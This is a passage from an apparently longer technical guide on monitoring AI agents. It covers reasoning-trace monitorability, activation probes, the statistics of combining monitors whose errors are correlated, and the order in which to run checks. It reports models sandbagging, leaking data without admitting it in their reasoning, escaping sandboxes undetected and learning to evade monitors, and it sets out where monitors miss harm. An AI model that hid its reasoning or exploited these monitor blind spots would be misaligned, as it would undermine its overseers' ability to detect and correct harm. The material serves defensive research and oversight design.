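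Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately assesses "diffuse sandbagging" and judges that catastrophic harm from it is "likely to be mitigated", but lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. A developer could reduce that uncertainty by training a copy of the model on correct answers to the same tests. If the score barely rose, the developer would have more reason to trust the original result, but a large rise wouldn't necessarily mean the model had sandbagged.

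## What reasoning traces add, and how signals combine

A low score or a wrong figure looks the same whether or not the agent intended it. Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they act, and a monitor can read this along with the tool calls. If the invoice agent writes that it will withhold the repair so that the finance manager doesn't give it more work, the monitor has evidence of intent that a diff could not provide.

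### What written reasoning can reveal

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that models that reason in human language give safety researchers an unusual opportunity, because a monitor can check their reasoning for intent to misbehave. It also calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends using it alongside other methods.

Reasoning can reveal a plan early. An agent might assemble a backdoor from three edits that each look harmless, but mention their purpose in its reasoning while making the first. Reasoning can also explain an action that looks odd, such as the public-holiday lookup. In Anthropic's SHADE-Arena tests (Section 8), the monitor missed less harm when it could read the agent's reasoning.

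A monitor can find harmful intent in an agent's reasoning only if the agent has that intent and writes it down. An agent that copies a vulnerability from neighbouring code has no harmful intent to write down, and the DeepSeek models in Section 6 leaked private data without writing anything that admitted it. Monitoring the reasoning therefore works best when a model has to work out the harm in writing and can't easily leave out the incriminating parts.

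### Both conditions are weakening

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report it is based on, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that AISI's tests measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models solved problems that would take at most about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also plan some kinds of harm without the plan appearing in its reasoning trace.

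AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to omit the content, the test doesn't show how often a model would hide something unprompted.

Monitors that read only actions are also becoming less effective. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI concludes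 that monitoring still helps, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

In March 2026, OpenAI published the study *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By September, only six months later, its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the post *astra is hard to monitor*, reported that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

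OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes by measuring how well a model performs without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. These measures roughly match the two conditions above. Models got better at unwritten reasoning as their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers work hard to lower it during pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

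The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can hide its reasoning may never do so. Still, the same changes that make models more capable seem to make their reasoning less reliable as evidence. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity.

When a model's reasoning becomes less revealing, developers may be able to recover some of their ability to monitor it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. This improved monitoring for three test models whose reasoning had become less revealing, one of them because it had learned to evade a monitor. The training doesn't use a monitor, so it gives the model no direct reward for fooling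 one. However, researchers had altered all three models for the test, and the method has not yet been shown to work on a model like GPT-6 Astra.

### Reading risk from internal activity

A monitor could read the model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. *Beyond the Black Box*, by two researchers at Barclays, tests this on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Just before each tool call, the monitor averages the model's activity over the last 32 tokens (short pieces of text). A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks this average into features a person can inspect. A probe then uses the features to predict whether the call is low, medium or high risk.

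The risk labels describe how consequential a call is. Looking something up is low risk, creating or changing a record is medium, and logging in, contacting outsiders or running dangerous commands is high. The researchers assigned these labels based on keywords.

The probe was right for 90.3% of calls by GPT-OSS and 88.5% by Gemma. Most calls were low risk, however, so a program that always answered "low" would have scored about 89% and 87%. The breakdown for GPT-OSS is more informative:

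| Actual risk | Calls | Probe was right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 876 | 818 (93%) |
| Medium | 42 | 24 (57%) |
| High | 69 | 49 (71%) |

The probe also labelled 20 of the 918 other calls as high risk, a false alarm rate of about 2%. It clearly picked up information about the call before the agent wrote it. But a developer can get much of this information more easily from the list of effects in Section 9. The probe also doesn't detect intent. The invoice agent's email to the supplier is a high-risk call whether or not it includes the bank details.

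A different probe might detect intent, but it would need examples of intent to learn from, and it might learn something else. The blue team's deception probes in Section 10, for example, also reacted to double negatives. The Barclays researchers found that a simpler probe on the raw activity was more accurate than their sparse probe on new calls from the same dataset, but they preferred the sparse one because a reviewer can see which features caused a warning. For the risk probe, these features often concerned passwords and accounts.

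### Combining two monitors

None of these signals is good enough alone, partly because harmful actions are rare. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million actions, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, about 0.9%, are correct.

A second monitor of the same quality can help in two ways. The developer can act only when both monitors flag an action, or whenever either one does. If the monitors make their errors independently, the rates for the first rule are:

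recall = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and false alarm rate = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

For the second rule, an action passes only if both monitors pass it:

recall = 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99, and false alarm rate = 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199

| Rule | Harmful actions flagged (of 100) | Harmless actions flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both must flag | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
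| Either may flag | 99 | about 19,900 | 0.5% |

Requiring two signals to agree removes 99% of the false alarms but misses nine harmful actions that one signal would have caught. It works well because each flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.9/0.01, or 90. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. One flag raises them to 90 to 9,999, and two independent flags raise them to 8,100 to 9,999, which is almost even.

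### When the monitors share their mistakes

The calculation assumes that the monitors are independent, but real monitors rarely are. In the extreme case, the second monitor is a copy of the first, so it flags the same actions and requiring both to agree changes nothing.

Suppose instead that half of each monitor's errors come from something that affects both. For example, both might mistake an unusual backup script for theft, or accept a memo that supposedly authorises an export. Out of a million harmless actions, both monitors now wrongly flag the same 5,000 or so, instead of 100. Both flag about 85 of the 100 harmful actions, slightly more than before, but only 1.7% of the shared flags are correct. Raising the alarm when either monitor flags an action now misses about five harmful actions instead of one, because both monitors overlook the same ones.

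Language models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, but also between individually accurate models, regardless of developer. Among models used as judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found about as much overlap between providers as within one. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict, and neither supports treating models from different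 companies as independent. The same seems to be true of monitors for agents. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that competent monitors agreed far more than weak ones and gained less from being combined.

A developer can estimate how much a panel of judges is worth by dividing the number of judges *n* by a penalty for their average correlation ρ:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

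*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a calculation of this kind in which nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about two effective votes. By this formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44.

Monitors that use different kinds of signals should miss fewer of the same cases. A rule about recipients and a model that reads diffs are unlikely to miss the same action by accident, and a persuasive memo can't influence the rule. Giving more evidence to a single judge doesn't have the same benefit. SWEADV's combined detector, for example, explained away backdoors in the patches it read. An attacker can also search for an action that passes every check. Developers should therefore measure how often their monitors miss the same harmful cases, rather than multiply separately measured error rates.

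### What each signal can see

The table shows what a signal could reveal about the four harms, assuming the monitor reads its input correctly and the policies are complete.

| Harm | Relevance | Diff | Permissions and data flow | Effects | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a useful patch | No | Yes, in the changed lines | Only if the edit is out of bounds | Only once someone triggers it | If the agent writes down its intent |
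| Private data in a legitimate call | No | No, if no file changes | Yes, if the data carries a label | Yes, if the system holds the call | If the agent mentions the data |
| Subtle sabotage of the result | No | Sometimes, in the code behind the result | No | Only by comparison with an independent result | If the agent writes down its intent |
| Sandbagging | No | No | No | Only that the work is missing | If the agent writes down its intent |

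The entries under relevance refer to a check on the whole action, not on each part of it (see Section 4).

Reasoning is the only signal that might help detect all four harms, but in each case its usefulness depends on what the agent chooses to write. No other signal in the table helps much with sandbagging, so the evaluator has to test the model's ability directly, as in Section 10.

### Which checks to run first

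Rules written in ordinary code should run on every action, because they take little compute and the agent can't change their result by arguing. For the invoice agent, they would check the recipient, the file's location, the labels on the data and the type of effect the action would have.

The remaining actions don't all need the same level of review. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task. The agent can open a log once that action passes the rules. An edit to the export code can stay in a shadow copy until a model has reviewed the diff. If the edit touches a permission check, or if the agent wants to email someone outside the company, a person should review the action before it takes effect.

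This ordering also makes it practical to let either of two monitors stop an action. Suppose that 10,000 of the million actions are irreversible and that these include 50 of the 100 harmful ones. Two independent monitors would catch 49 or 50 of these harmful actions and raise about 198 false alarms, so about 20% of the flags would be correct. Applying the same rule to all million actions raised almost 20,000 false alarms. For the other 990,000 actions, the developer could use one monitor as a filter and send only its flags to the second. This saves work, but the second monitor can't catch harmful actions that the filter misses.

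An agent's reasoning can inform a monitor but can also mislead it, which is why Anthropic's coding monitor doesn't receive the agent's prose. A developer could give the reasoning to a separate monitor that can block an action but can't release one that another check has blocked. The monitor could then catch a harmful plan in the reasoning, but a convincing excuse wouldn't get a blocked action released. If another check blocked a harmless action by mistake, a person would have to consider the agent's explanation.

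### What relevance contributes

Relevance can be another of these flags. It is more useful when the harm an agent is likely to do is off task. In the example from Section 4, a flag from the perfect judge multiplied the odds of harm by 48 when most harm was off task, but by only 1.5 when most harm was on task.

A relevance check is therefore useful for catching crude prompt injections and agents that drift off task, including in ways that no rule covers. It can also flag actions with no obvious connection to the request for more resource-intensive checks.

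Passing a relevance check should count for much less than failing one. The finance manager's system can stop an action because it seems irrelevant, but it shouldn't release an email that breaks a data-flow rule just because the supplier's answer would help with the repair.
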